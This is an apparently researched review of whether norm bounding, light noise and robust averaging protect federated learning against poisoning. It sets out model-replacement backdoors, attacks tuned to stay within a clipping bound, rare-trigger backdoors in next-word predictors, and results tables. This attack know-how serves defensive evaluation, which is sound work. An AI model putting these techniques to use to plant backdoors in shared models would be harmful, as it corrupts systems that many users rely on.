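# Do Norm Bounding and Other Simple Defenses Protect Federated Learning from Realistic Attackers?

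## What is federated poisoning, and which defenses count as simple?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate phones or inside several organisations. A central server sends out the current model, and each participant (a client) trains it a little on local data and sends back only the resulting changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the messages people type and the photos they delete or share would make excellent training data, but people have good reasons not to upload them. Google later used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its own keyboard and in "Hey Siri", according to a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), *Advances and Open Problems in Federated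 Learning*.

The server never sees the training data, so it can't directly check what a client did with the model. In federated poisoning, someone who controls a few clients exploits this by sending back changes that make the model worse or cause it to misbehave on particular inputs. This clearly works against an unprotected server if enough clients are hostile. Researchers disagree about whether realistic attackers, who probably control very few clients, can still do it when the server uses simple defenses.

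### One round of training

Write N for the total number of clients, n for the number that take part in one round, and T for the number of rounds. A round of federated averaging, the standard method, goes like this:

1. The server picks n clients at random (client sampling). A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current model $w_t$, which is a very long list of numbers.
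3. Each chosen client k trains that model on its own data for a few passes and arrives at a slightly different model $w_t^k$.
4. The client sends back its update, the difference $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$.
5. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If $S_t$ is the set of chosen clients and $s_k$ the number of training examples on client k, the new model is

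$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k\in S_t} s_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k\in S_t} s_k}$$

The server learning rate η sets how far the model moves in one round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues write the rule in this form in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). With η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models.

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are devices such as phones. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part in training a model once or never, so an attacker with one phone among a billion hardly matters. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are institutions, such as hospitals that want a shared model of medical scans they cannot pool. There are at most about a hundred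 clients, and normally all of them take part in every round, so n = N and an attacker who controls one hospital among ten is present in every round.

Data also differ between clients, which the literature calls heterogeneity or non-IID data. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, each client might hold one person's writing. Heterogeneity makes defenses harder to design because an honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update.

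An update can compromise privacy by revealing the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that uses word counts, where the update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, prevents this leak. But it also helps attackers, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, because a server that cannot see individual updates cannot identify a suspicious one or trace it to its sender.

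### What the attacker does

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, for example by relabelling every handwritten 1 as an 8, but doesn't change the training software. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and can send any list of numbers as an update. Bad data can reach the shared model only through an update, so a defense that works against arbitrary updates also works against bad data.

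Model poisoning can be far more efficient than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants and no defense, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on their hidden task with model poisoning, compared with 400 for data poisoning. But feeding bad data to an app is much easier than breaking into a phone's operating system, so a data poisoner can plausibly recruit more phones.

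Attackers also have different aims. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, for example by making a keyboard's suggestions worse for everybody. A backdoor, which some authors call a "targeted attack", makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose but work normally otherwise. The standard example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. Sun and colleagues also imagine a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still sorts poisoning by access and aim.

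Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks deserve more worry. Sun and colleagues chose backdoors because a general loss of accuracy is easier to notice. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, chose untargeted attacks because an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. Both points seem partly right, since a collapse in accuracy is obvious but a loss of three points probably isn't.

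### The defenses

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single malicious participant can set a plain average of the updates to any value. If all n updates count equally and the attacker wants the average to be U, the attacker sends n·U minus the sum of everybody else's updates. The proof assumes the attacker knows those other updates. The malicious update may also have to be enormous, which suggests limiting the size of each update as a defense.

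Norm bounding, or clipping, limits the size of each update. The size here is the Euclidean length $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The server fixes a norm bound τ and replaces each update by

$$\Delta\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

If the norm bound τ is 3, an update of length 12 is scaled down to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction, while an update of length 2 is unchanged. The server then averages the updates as usual. It could instead discard updates longer than τ, but Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows τ will stay under it, so both policies would have the same effect on the attacker's updates.

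Weak differential privacy applies norm bounding and then adds a little Gaussian noise to the result. Full differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single participant's data changes the trained model much, and achieving it usually takes enough noise to hurt accuracy. The weak version adds too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Sun and colleagues chose the amount by experiment, aiming only to disturb an attack.

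Robust averaging replaces the average itself with a rule that discards or discounts outliers. It comes from research on "Byzantine" failures, in which some machines in a network may send anything. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each entry of the update separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Suppose five clients send 1, 2, 2, 3 and 90 for some entry. The plain average is 19.6, the median is 2, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is about 2.3.

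Multi-Krum selects whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n updates are malicious and scores each update by its mean squared distance to its n − f nearest updates (counting itself). It then averages the m updates with the lowest scores; with m = 1 the rule is called Krum. Blanchard and colleagues showed that if the score covered all the updates instead of only the nearest, colluding attackers could send some far-off updates to shift the centre of the group, then place one more at the new centre, where it would get the lowest score. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

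The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The plain average minimises the total squared distance, and the squaring lets a single distant update shift the result a long way. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduced the geometric median to federated learning. The geometric median stays within a bounded distance of the honest updates as long as the corrupted ones carry less than half of the total weight.

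Bareilles and colleagues evaluate any such rule by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between its output and the honest average to the variance of the honest updates. No rule can get this ratio below f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers. With 50 updates, the lower bound is about 0.02 for one attacker and 2 for 20 attackers. Because the ratio is relative to the variance, the same guarantee permits a larger error when honest clients' data are more heterogeneous.

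These defenses differ in how well they work with secure aggregation. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all compare updates with one another, so in their ordinary form the server must see each update. Pillutla and colleagues compute an approximate geometric median from a few repeated secure averages, which takes about three times the communication. Their method assumes that even corrupted devices follow the averaging protocol. Norm bounding clips each update separately, so clients could do the clipping themselves, but the server would then need cryptographic proof that they did. Adding noise is compatible with secure aggregation because the server can add it to the sum.

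The table shows this alongside the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for each rule when there is no attack, on the image dataset CIFAR-10 split unevenly among 1,000 clients.

| Rule | Must the server see single updates? | Must it guess the number of attackers? | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | No | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | No, if clients can prove they clipped | No, but it must choose τ | 86.6% |
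| Weak differential privacy | As for norm bounding | No, but it must choose τ and the noise | Not in the comparison |
| Coordinate-wise median | Yes | No | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | Yes | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Yes | Yes | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | No, with repeated secure averages | No | 84.6% |

"Simple" has no official definition. Shejwalkar and colleagues look for defenses that give good accuracy with little computation and memory, so they test norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. They leave out Krum, whose accuracy drops to 46.9% in the same comparison, and methods that need a public dataset or provide formal certificates for each prediction. Multi-Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of updates, while norm bounding needs only one length per update. For a system that uses secure aggregation,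 norm bounding with or without noise is the most natural candidate.

### The claim in dispute

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one client, chosen in one round, could replace the shared model with a backdoored one. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that clipping and light noise held off such attacks on a handwriting task. In 2020, Wang and colleagues got past that defense with "edge-case" backdoors, which are built on inputs that rarely occur in ordinary data. Avent and colleagues, in a later revision of their survey, took this result to mean that the defense was still unproven. Shejwalkar and colleagues then studied untargeted attacks under conditions closer to those of working systems and concluded that simple defenses are enough. Google researchers contributed to both the Sun and Shejwalkar studies. They are well placed to know what a real deployment looks like, but they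 also have a product to defend, so their assumptions deserve a close look.

The reassuring claim is that poisoning does little harm if attackers control few clients, the server samples a small share of clients in each round, and every update stays within a norm bound. Under these conditions, accuracy should barely fall and backdoors should mostly fail to take hold. The claim also depends on other, unstated conditions.

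- The compromised fraction ε, the share of all clients the attacker controls, is small. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow up to 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They draw these limits from surveys and discussions with experts; nobody counted compromised phones. They also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. In a population of a billion, 0.01% is still 100,000 devices.
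- The sample is random and n is much smaller than N. A round then contains εn attackers on average, which for ε = 0.01% and n = 1,000 means one attacker every ten rounds. Cross-silo systems, where everyone takes part every time, do not meet this condition.
- The bound really applies to every update, including the attacker's, and τ is low enough to hinder an attack without slowing honest training.
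- Honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker is after, and so keep teaching the model the right answer. Sun and colleagues deliberately allowed for this in their experiments, unlike the attack papers they were answering.
- Honest updates resemble one another. This matters most for robust averaging, which may otherwise discard honest clients with unusual data along with the attackers.
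- The attacker gains little by planning over many rounds. Sun and colleagues left this one open, and said that an attacker who expects several turns might find a better strategy than those they tried.

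## Why does limiting the size of each update weaken an attacker?

Averaging alone weakens an attacker. If one client among 30 trains on poisoned data and sends the result unchanged, the server averages that update with 29 honest ones, so it contributes only a thirtieth of its original size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this as their baseline attack, and the backdoor quickly disappeared from the shared model. An attacker can offset the averaging by sending a much larger update, which a norm bound prevents.

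### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues called their method model replacement. The attacker receives the current model $w_t$ and trains a backdoored version of it, $w^*$, on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples so that it still does its normal job. The aim is to make the server adopt $w^*$ as the next shared model. If all n updates count equally, the attacker sends

$$\Delta^{\text{att}} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(w^* - w_t)$$

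The multiplier n/η cancels the server's own scaling, so the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\Big(\Delta^{\text{att}} + \sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_t^k\Big) = w^* + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_t^k$$

The shared model is now the attacker's model plus the honest clients' updates from that round. A real attacker can't see those updates and has to hope that their sum is small.

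That is why the attack needs a nearly converged model. Early in training, all the clients' updates move the model toward the same common patterns, such as frequent words, so they add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later, each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and the updates largely cancel out. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last. If an operator keeps training a model after it has converged, the attacker can wait until then to insert the backdoor.

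Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack without a defense on CIFAR-10 images, with 10 of 100 clients per round, and on Reddit posts, with 100 of 83,293 clients per round. The multiplier was about 100 in both cases. A single attacker in a single round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without hurting accuracy on the main task. The attacker doesn't need to know n and η, since smaller multipliers also worked and an attacker who participates in several rounds can raise the multiplier until the backdoor appears.

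### What clipping changes

With norm bounding, the server shrinks the attacker's update to length τ at most and then multiplies it by η/n as before. One attacker can therefore move the model in one round by at most

$$\frac{\eta\tau}{n}$$

Attackers in the same round can coordinate, but clipping limits how far j of them can move the global model to at most jητ/n. Without clipping, they could move it any distance.

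The attacker can still multiply its update, but only up to a norm of τ. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their attacker a better strategy, which is to find a backdoored model within ητ/n of the current one and multiply the difference by n/η, so that the update stays just within the bound. The attacker finds this model by projected gradient descent, which means training as usual and moving the model back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it leaves. Clipping thus limits the attacker to replacing the current model with a very close neighbour, rather than with any model it likes.

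*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, tested clipping against model replacement in a single round. Clipping cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwriting data. It did much less against attackers who controlled 10% of the clients and attacked whenever the server picked them, over 300 rounds. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a fixed pixel pattern fell only from 58.2% to 48.9%. Clipping therefore stops the single-round attack, but attackers can still succeed by sending malicious updates over many rounds.

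The formula assumes that all updates count equally. Standard federated averaging instead weights each update by how much data the client reports having, which the server can't check. Suppose 30 clients hold equal amounts of data, but one of them is an attacker that claims to have ten times as much. The attacker's share of the average rises from 1/30 to 10/39, and the limit on the shift rises almost eightfold. Dao and colleagues use equal weights for this reason.

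### How many turns does an attacker get?

If the attacker controls K = εN clients and the server draws n clients at random without replacement, the number A of attackers in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(A=j)=\frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the same calculation as for the number of aces in a hand of cards. Its average is εn. Each appearance moves the model by at most ητ/n, so over T rounds the attackers' own pushes add up, on average, to at most

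$$T\cdot \varepsilon n\cdot\frac{\eta\tau}{n}=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\tau\,T$$

The number of clients per round, n, cancels out, because a larger n lets the attacker take part in more rounds but makes each malicious update count for less. Consistent with this, Shejwalkar and colleagues varied n with 1% of clients compromised and saw no noticeable effect on untargeted attacks against the robust rules. The exception was model poisoning against the plain average, where one unclipped attacker is enough to stop further learning. In that case, a larger n strengthened the attack by raising the chance that a round included a compromised client.

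Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiments use N = 3,383 clients, n = 30 per round and η = 1. If ε = 0.33%, or about 11 attackers, a round includes about 0.1 attackers on average. About 91% of rounds contain no attacker, 9% contain one, and only 0.4% contain two or more. With a norm bound of τ = 3, each appearance moves the model by at most 3/30 = 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds the attackers appear about 98 times, for a total push of at most about 10. Luck matters little over so many rounds, since even a run two standard deviations above the average would have about 117 appearances and a total push of at most 11.7.

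Suppose the backdoored model lies at a distance of 2 from the current one, about the length of a fairly large honest update in those experiments. Without clipping, the attacker can cover that distance in one round by sending a boosted update of length 60. With clipping, the attacker must take part in at least 20 rounds, which takes roughly 200 rounds of training, even if nothing pushes the model back.

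The compromised fraction matters enormously here. The table uses the same n, τ and η but assumes a large population.

| Compromised fraction ε | Average attackers per round | Rounds with no attacker | Largest expected total push in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 4% | 300 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 74% | 30 |
| 0.33% | 0.1 | 91% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 97% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.3 |

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against clipping with noise, and it remained effective when attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in a round, or 50 of 1,000. They considered this a realistic threat. The disagreement is largely about ε, because with ε = 0.01%, random sampling would practically never put 50 attackers in one round.

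Sampling clients is a bigger problem for robust averaging than for clipping, because robust averaging fails if attackers make up half of a round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani et al., 2024) covers the extreme case of one client per round, where training is safe only if the server never draws an attacker. The probability of that is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, or about 4% for the 11 attackers above over 1,000 rounds. If the server instead draws 10 clients per round from a population of 100 with 10 attackers, attackers make up at least half of the sample about once in 1,500 rounds. Clipping has no such threshold, because even a round made up entirely of attackers moves the model by at most ητ. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik et al., 2023) uses a related method, clipping the differences between successive gradients,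 to prove that training can survive such rounds.

### How honest updates undo a backdoor

The total of 10 in the example assumes that every push points in the same direction and that nobody pushes back. The attacker has to work out how to align its pushes across rounds, but opposing pushes occur without anyone planning them.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neurotoxin* why backdoors fade, using a toy case in which the backdoored model differs from the shared one in a single weight. Once the attacker is gone, any honest client that uses this weight may move it back, so the backdoor is less likely to remain intact with each round. It fades faster when honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the attacker's inputs. Similarly, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor on green cars faded faster than one on cars in front of striped walls, probably because green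 cars are closer to honest clients' data.

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly backdoors fade on a word-prediction task with 8,000 devices, 10 per round, and clipping. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. In the worked example an attacker returns about every 10 rounds, so a backdoor that faded at this speed would be badly weakened but not gone when the attacker returned. With ε = 0.01% and 30 clients per round, the average gap is over 300 rounds, long enough to erase it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows that attackers who appear rarely push less in total and also lose more of each push before the next one.

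To estimate how much this could matter, suppose honest training removes a fixed share ρ of the attacker's accumulated shift each round. The average shift then stops growing with T and settles at ηετ/ρ. If half of any given shift disappears every 10 rounds, ρ is about 6.7%, and the shift in the worked example settles near 0.15 instead of reaching 10. This is only a rough estimate, because Zhang and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy, not distance, and the two may not shrink together.

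It also wrongly assumes that all backdoors fade alike. The attack that Zhang and colleagues designed uses the previous round's combined update to find the weights that honest clients change most, and avoids changing them. Their backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds, and a backdoor with an optimised trigger held for more than 1,000 further rounds while older ones gradually declined. These results are hard to reconcile with *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), which treats a backdoor as completely gone after a certain number of consecutive honest steps.

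A result in *STAIN-FL* (2026) is more worrying for the sampling argument. Backdoors from continuous poisoning settled below 25% accuracy within 53 rounds after the attack ended, while those from sparse, gradual poisoning took 250 rounds. Client sampling forces attackers into sparse poisoning, so it may slow them down but leave them with a more durable backdoor.

The operator can't fix this by changing the server learning rate η, because it scales honest and malicious updates alike. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made an undefended model learn a backdoor faster but also forget it faster once the attack stopped, while a rate of 0.1 slowed both. They recommend an intermediate rate of 0.4 to 0.6.

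### What the bound leaves open

The displacement bound limits how far the parameters move, but a small move can still change the model's behavior a lot. A neural network's output can be very sensitive to some combinations of weights and barely affected by others, so a shift of 0.1 might do nothing or might be enough to hold a backdoor. The bound also covers only the direct effect of the attackers' updates. Honest clients start their training from the shifted model, so their later updates change too, and the final model could in principle differ from the unattacked one by more than the bound.

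Showing that two models have similar parameters isn't enough to prove that they make the same predictions. In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) have the server clip the whole model and add noise in every round. To make a prediction, the server creates many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote. The noise smooths the model's behavior, which lets them prove that a sufficiently small backdoor can't change the vote. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues report that this method reaches only 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than 20 points below norm bounding. Plain norm bounding lacks the smoothing, so it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

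Finally, the bound grows with the number of rounds. The total of 10 after 1,000 rounds becomes 100 after 10,000, and a keyboard model may train for as long as the product exists. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran one long test of slow poisoning, an untargeted attack with ε = 0.1% over 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than 5% under norm bounding and did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. More rounds seem to help the attacker a little when clipping is the only defense, but far less than they would if the effect of every malicious update persisted.

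## Do clipping and light noise stop backdoors?

Sun and colleagues found that clipping and light noise stopped backdoors on a handwriting task, even with an attacker in every round. A year earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried the same defenses on word prediction, and the backdoor survived unless the settings were strict enough to harm the model's performance. Later experiments suggest that both results were right for the tasks tested.

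### The handwriting experiments

Each of the 3,383 clients held about 100 images of digits handwritten by one person, taken from EMNIST, a public dataset that records who wrote each image. In every round, the server drew 30 clients, and each trained a small five-layer image classifier for five passes over its own images.

The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s and did not need it to misclassify anyone else's. Sun and colleagues picked a group of target writers and gave the attacker those writers' 7s labelled as 1s, about 300 images for 30 writers. Honest clients held correctly labelled copies of the same images. If the target writers themselves took part as honest clients, the server selected one of them about once every four rounds (30 × 30/3,383 ≈ 0.27 per round), and that client trained the model on the correct labels.

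Attackers participated on one of two schedules. Under random sampling, the number of attackers in each round varied by chance. Under a fixed frequency, exactly one attacker appeared in every round for ε = 3.3% (about 112 attackers in total) and in every tenth round for ε = 0.33% (about 11). The fixed schedule made attacks slightly more effective. It also made the effect of each attack easier to see, so Sun and colleagues used it for their main analysis.

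With no defense or a loose norm bound of 10, the attack's success depended largely on ε and fell off once attackers made up less than 1% of clients.

They then compared bounds of 3, 5 and 10 with an attacker in every round. The attacker knew the bound and trained a backdoored model to fit within it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 therefore let the attacker move the model at most 1.5 times as far as a fairly large honest update could, while a bound of 10 allowed five times as far. The bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but the bound of 5 was too loose to stop it. Sun and colleagues show these results as curves, but a later paper by Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, reports that the bound of 3 cut the backdoor's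 success rate from 89% to 5%.

The backdoor also got harder to insert as the number of target writers rose. Sun and colleagues tried 10, 20, 30 and 50 writers with the bound at 10. With more target writers, a model of fixed size has to fit more exceptions without getting worse at its main task, and more honest clients hold images that contradict the attacker. An attacker would therefore do better to pick a narrow target, which is the idea behind later edge-case attacks. Sun and colleagues varied the number of writers only at this loose bound, so it's unclear how well a bound of 3 works against a smaller target.

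Finally, Sun and colleagues set the bound to 5, which had failed on its own, and added Gaussian noise to each entry of the update. This weakened the backdoor further without hurting the main task much. The amount of noise is unclear because they call 0.025 the variance in the text but σ, the standard deviation, in the plot. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.16, more than six times as large. They give no method for choosing the bound or the noise, and say only that some reasonable values worked.

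This test was hard in one respect, because its ε of 3.3% is 330 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues later considered realistic for model poisoning. But it covered only one easy task, with honest clients who could correct the error and an attacker who planned each round separately. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead search directly for the most harmful update within the bound.

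### An earlier test that went the other way

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used Reddit posts and a next-word prediction model. Their attackers chose a trigger sentence and the word the model should suggest at its end. With 1,000 clients in the round, the server clipped every update and added Gaussian noise to the average. The attackers trained without any limit and then scaled the result down to fit the clipping bound, which they knew because the server sends it to all clients.

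The backdoor survived for only some trigger sentences when attackers made up at least 5% of the round. The noise experiment excluded five of the ten sentences because their backdoored models needed updates longer than the bound of 15. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did. With noise of 0.1, the attack still reached 25% accuracy on its hidden task, which is higher than the model's accuracy of about 20% on ordinary next words.

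The length of the update an attacker needs depends on the words in the backdoor. In a separate measurement, teaching the model to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. A rarer last word, "palatable", took 89.5, and a very common one, "amazing", took 37.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" in the trigger reduced the length further, to 26.7. So a norm bound mostly rules out backdoors that go against common usage, and it restrains an attacker much less when the trigger is rare and the answer is a common word.

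Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that bounds low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, a bound of 3 caused almost no loss of accuracy. Several differences between the experiments probably explain the conflicting results.

One is the attackers' combined strength in a round. If the server takes a plain average, 50 attackers among 1,000 clients with a bound of 15 can move the model by up to 50 × 15/1,000 = 0.75, while a single attacker among 30 clients with a bound of 3 can move it by up to 3/30 = 0.1. The two models differ in size, so the distances aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

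The two groups also measured success differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the model straight after the attackers' round, because they count an attack as successful if the backdoor works for even one round. Sun and colleagues kept testing the model over many rounds, which gave honest clients time to undo the damage.

Honest clients could also undo less of the backdoor in the word predictor. About 94% of its weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own posts. If few honest clients use the trigger words, their updates will rarely change those words' embeddings.

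A low bound reduces accuracy only if it shortens many honest updates. On the digit task, a bound of 3 left at least nine in ten honest updates unchanged. Honest and malicious updates probably differ less in size for a word predictor with 10 million weights and very different users.

### Four datasets, four defenses

Naseri and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2022, compared norm bounding and weak differential privacy with two versions of full differential privacy. Full differential privacy has an exact definition. For a training method M, any set A of possible results, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, it requires

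$$P[M(D)\in A]\ \le\ e^{B}\,P[M(D')\in A]+\delta$$

B is the privacy budget (most papers write it as ε, which this report uses for the compromised fraction), and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. With B = 3, adding one person can make a result at most about 20 times as likely, and with B = 8 the limit is about 3,000 times.

In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise, and the privacy guarantee covers everything one client contributes. In the local version that Naseri and colleagues used, each client clips and adds noise during its own training, and the guarantee covers only individual records in the client's data.

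They placed one attacker in every round, for 300 rounds, and averaged five runs. Since they drew different numbers of clients for each dataset, the attacker's share of a round varied:

- On EMNIST, with 2,400 clients and 24 per round, the attacker made up 4.2% of the round. It turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image 0.
- On CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 clients and 10 per round, the share was 10%. The attacker labelled red cars as cats.
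- On Reddit posts, with 51,548 clients and about 10 per round, it was again about 10%. The attacker chose the endings of three sentences about London.
- On Sentiment140, a set of tweets sorted into positive and negative, there were 660,120 clients and about 99 per round, so the share was about 1%. The attacker made tweets containing "I feel great" count as negative.

The table gives backdoor accuracy first and main-task accuracy after the slash, in percent. The two right-hand columns show the strictest privacy budgets tested, from 1.2 to 3.

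| Dataset | No defense | Norm bounding | Weak differential privacy | Local | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 88 / 92 | τ = 5: 37 / 90; τ = 3: 7 / 90 | 16 / about 90 | 10 / 62 or 69 | 6 / 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 / 84 | τ = 10: 26 / no loss | 14 / little changed | 10 / 67 | 8 / 78 |
| Reddit, three sentences | 83, 78, 81 / 19 | τ = 10: 62, 60, 70 / 20 | 57, 55, 60 / 17 | 45, 43, 55 / 15 | 40, 39, 50 / 16 |
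| Sentiment140 | 95 / 80 | τ = 15: 43 / 80 | 35 / little changed | 20 / 58 | 15 / 55 |

(For local privacy on EMNIST, Naseri and colleagues give the main-task accuracy as 62% in some places and 69% in another.)

They describe the EMNIST runs as a reproduction of the 2019 study, but they use a different backdoor. Honest clients have no images with the attacker's white pixel, so they can't correct the backdoor directly. A norm bound of 3 still cut the backdoor to 7%, close to the earlier 5%. The 2019 result therefore seems to depend less on corrective data from honest clients than one might have feared, at least for digits.

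Naseri and colleagues conclude that full differential privacy defends better than norm bounding, citing backdoor accuracy on EMNIST of 6% with central privacy and 37% with norm bounding. This comparison is unfair to norm bounding because the 37% comes from a bound of 5, whereas the central privacy run clipped at 3. With a bound of 3, clipping alone reduces backdoor accuracy to 7% and keeps about 90% accuracy on the main task. Adding the noise needed for real privacy lowered backdoor accuracy by only one more percentage point, and it lowered main-task accuracy by about 12 points. With a looser privacy budget of 8 and a bound of 5, central privacy left backdoor accuracy at 38%, no better than clipping at 5 without noise.

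Noise helped more on the other datasets. At the same bound of 10, central differential privacy lowered backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26% to 8%, and on Reddit by about 20 percentage points for each sentence. On Sentiment140, backdoor accuracy fell to 15%, but the model's accuracy on its main task also dropped, to 55%, which is barely better than guessing between the two possible answers.

Reddit is the closest of the four datasets to what people type on a phone keyboard, and norm bounding helped least there. The backdoor's average success rate over the three sentences fell only from 81% to 64%. Naseri and colleagues report only one bound for this dataset, so a lower one might have worked better, but the result fits what Bagdasaryan and colleagues found on the same kind of data. The CIFAR-10 result may overstate the protection, since clipping did much less against the pixel-pattern backdoor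 in the BackFed benchmark.

A second set of runs used more attackers, and all 100 clients took part in every EMNIST and CIFAR-10 round, as in a cross-silo system. With 50 attackers, backdoor accuracy was still 47% on EMNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10 under norm bounding, and 42% and 60% under weak differential privacy. Both defenses now also lowered accuracy on the main task. With weak differential privacy, it fell from about 96% to 84% on EMNIST. On Reddit, with 5% attackers among 100 clients per round, the three backdoors still had accuracies of 57%, 56% and 63% under norm bounding, and adding noise lowered each by only another three or four points.

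All of these cases have far more attackers than the cross-device systems the reassuring claim is about, so the figures show how the defenses behave under much heavier attack.

### What does noise add to clipping?

It's tempting to think that noise simply drowns out the attacker's signal. A rough calculation suggests otherwise.

The noise scale z is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight divided by the largest contribution one client can make after clipping. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so z is also the ratio of the noise along the attacker's direction to one malicious push. If an attacker pushes the same way in every round, the total push grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 rounds at z = 1, the attacker has made 100 pushes, and the noise in that direction is equivalent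 to about 10. An attacker who appears only every tenth round has made 10 pushes by then, which is about equal to the noise, but after 1,000 rounds has made 100 pushes against noise equivalent to about 32.

The noise in all the other directions probably matters more. In a model with a million weights, the total length of the noise is 1,000z times the longest contribution one client can make, which is five times even at z = 0.005. This noise moves every weight a little in every round. Dozens of honest clients repair the damage to the main task, but only the attacker repairs the backdoor, and the norm bound limits how much the attacker can repair at a time. This would explain why noise and clipping work better together than separately, but it is a guess, because neither Sun and colleagues nor Naseri and colleagues tested why noise helps.

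*PVBRF-ID* (2026), which tested intrusion detection in oil companies' computer networks, is consistent with these findings. A plain backdoor succeeded 99% of the time against clipping alone and against noise alone. Clipping had little effect because the malicious updates were already small. When the server used clipping and noise together, and also clipped the combined update, the success rate fell to 41%, 15% and 9% at noise scales of 0.5, 1 and 2. The model's score on its main task (an average over the classes, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.708 to 0.689, 0.680 and 0.615. The extra clipping makes it hard to tell how much of this came from the noise. When the attacker tripled the size of its update, clipping alone cut the success rate to about 5%.

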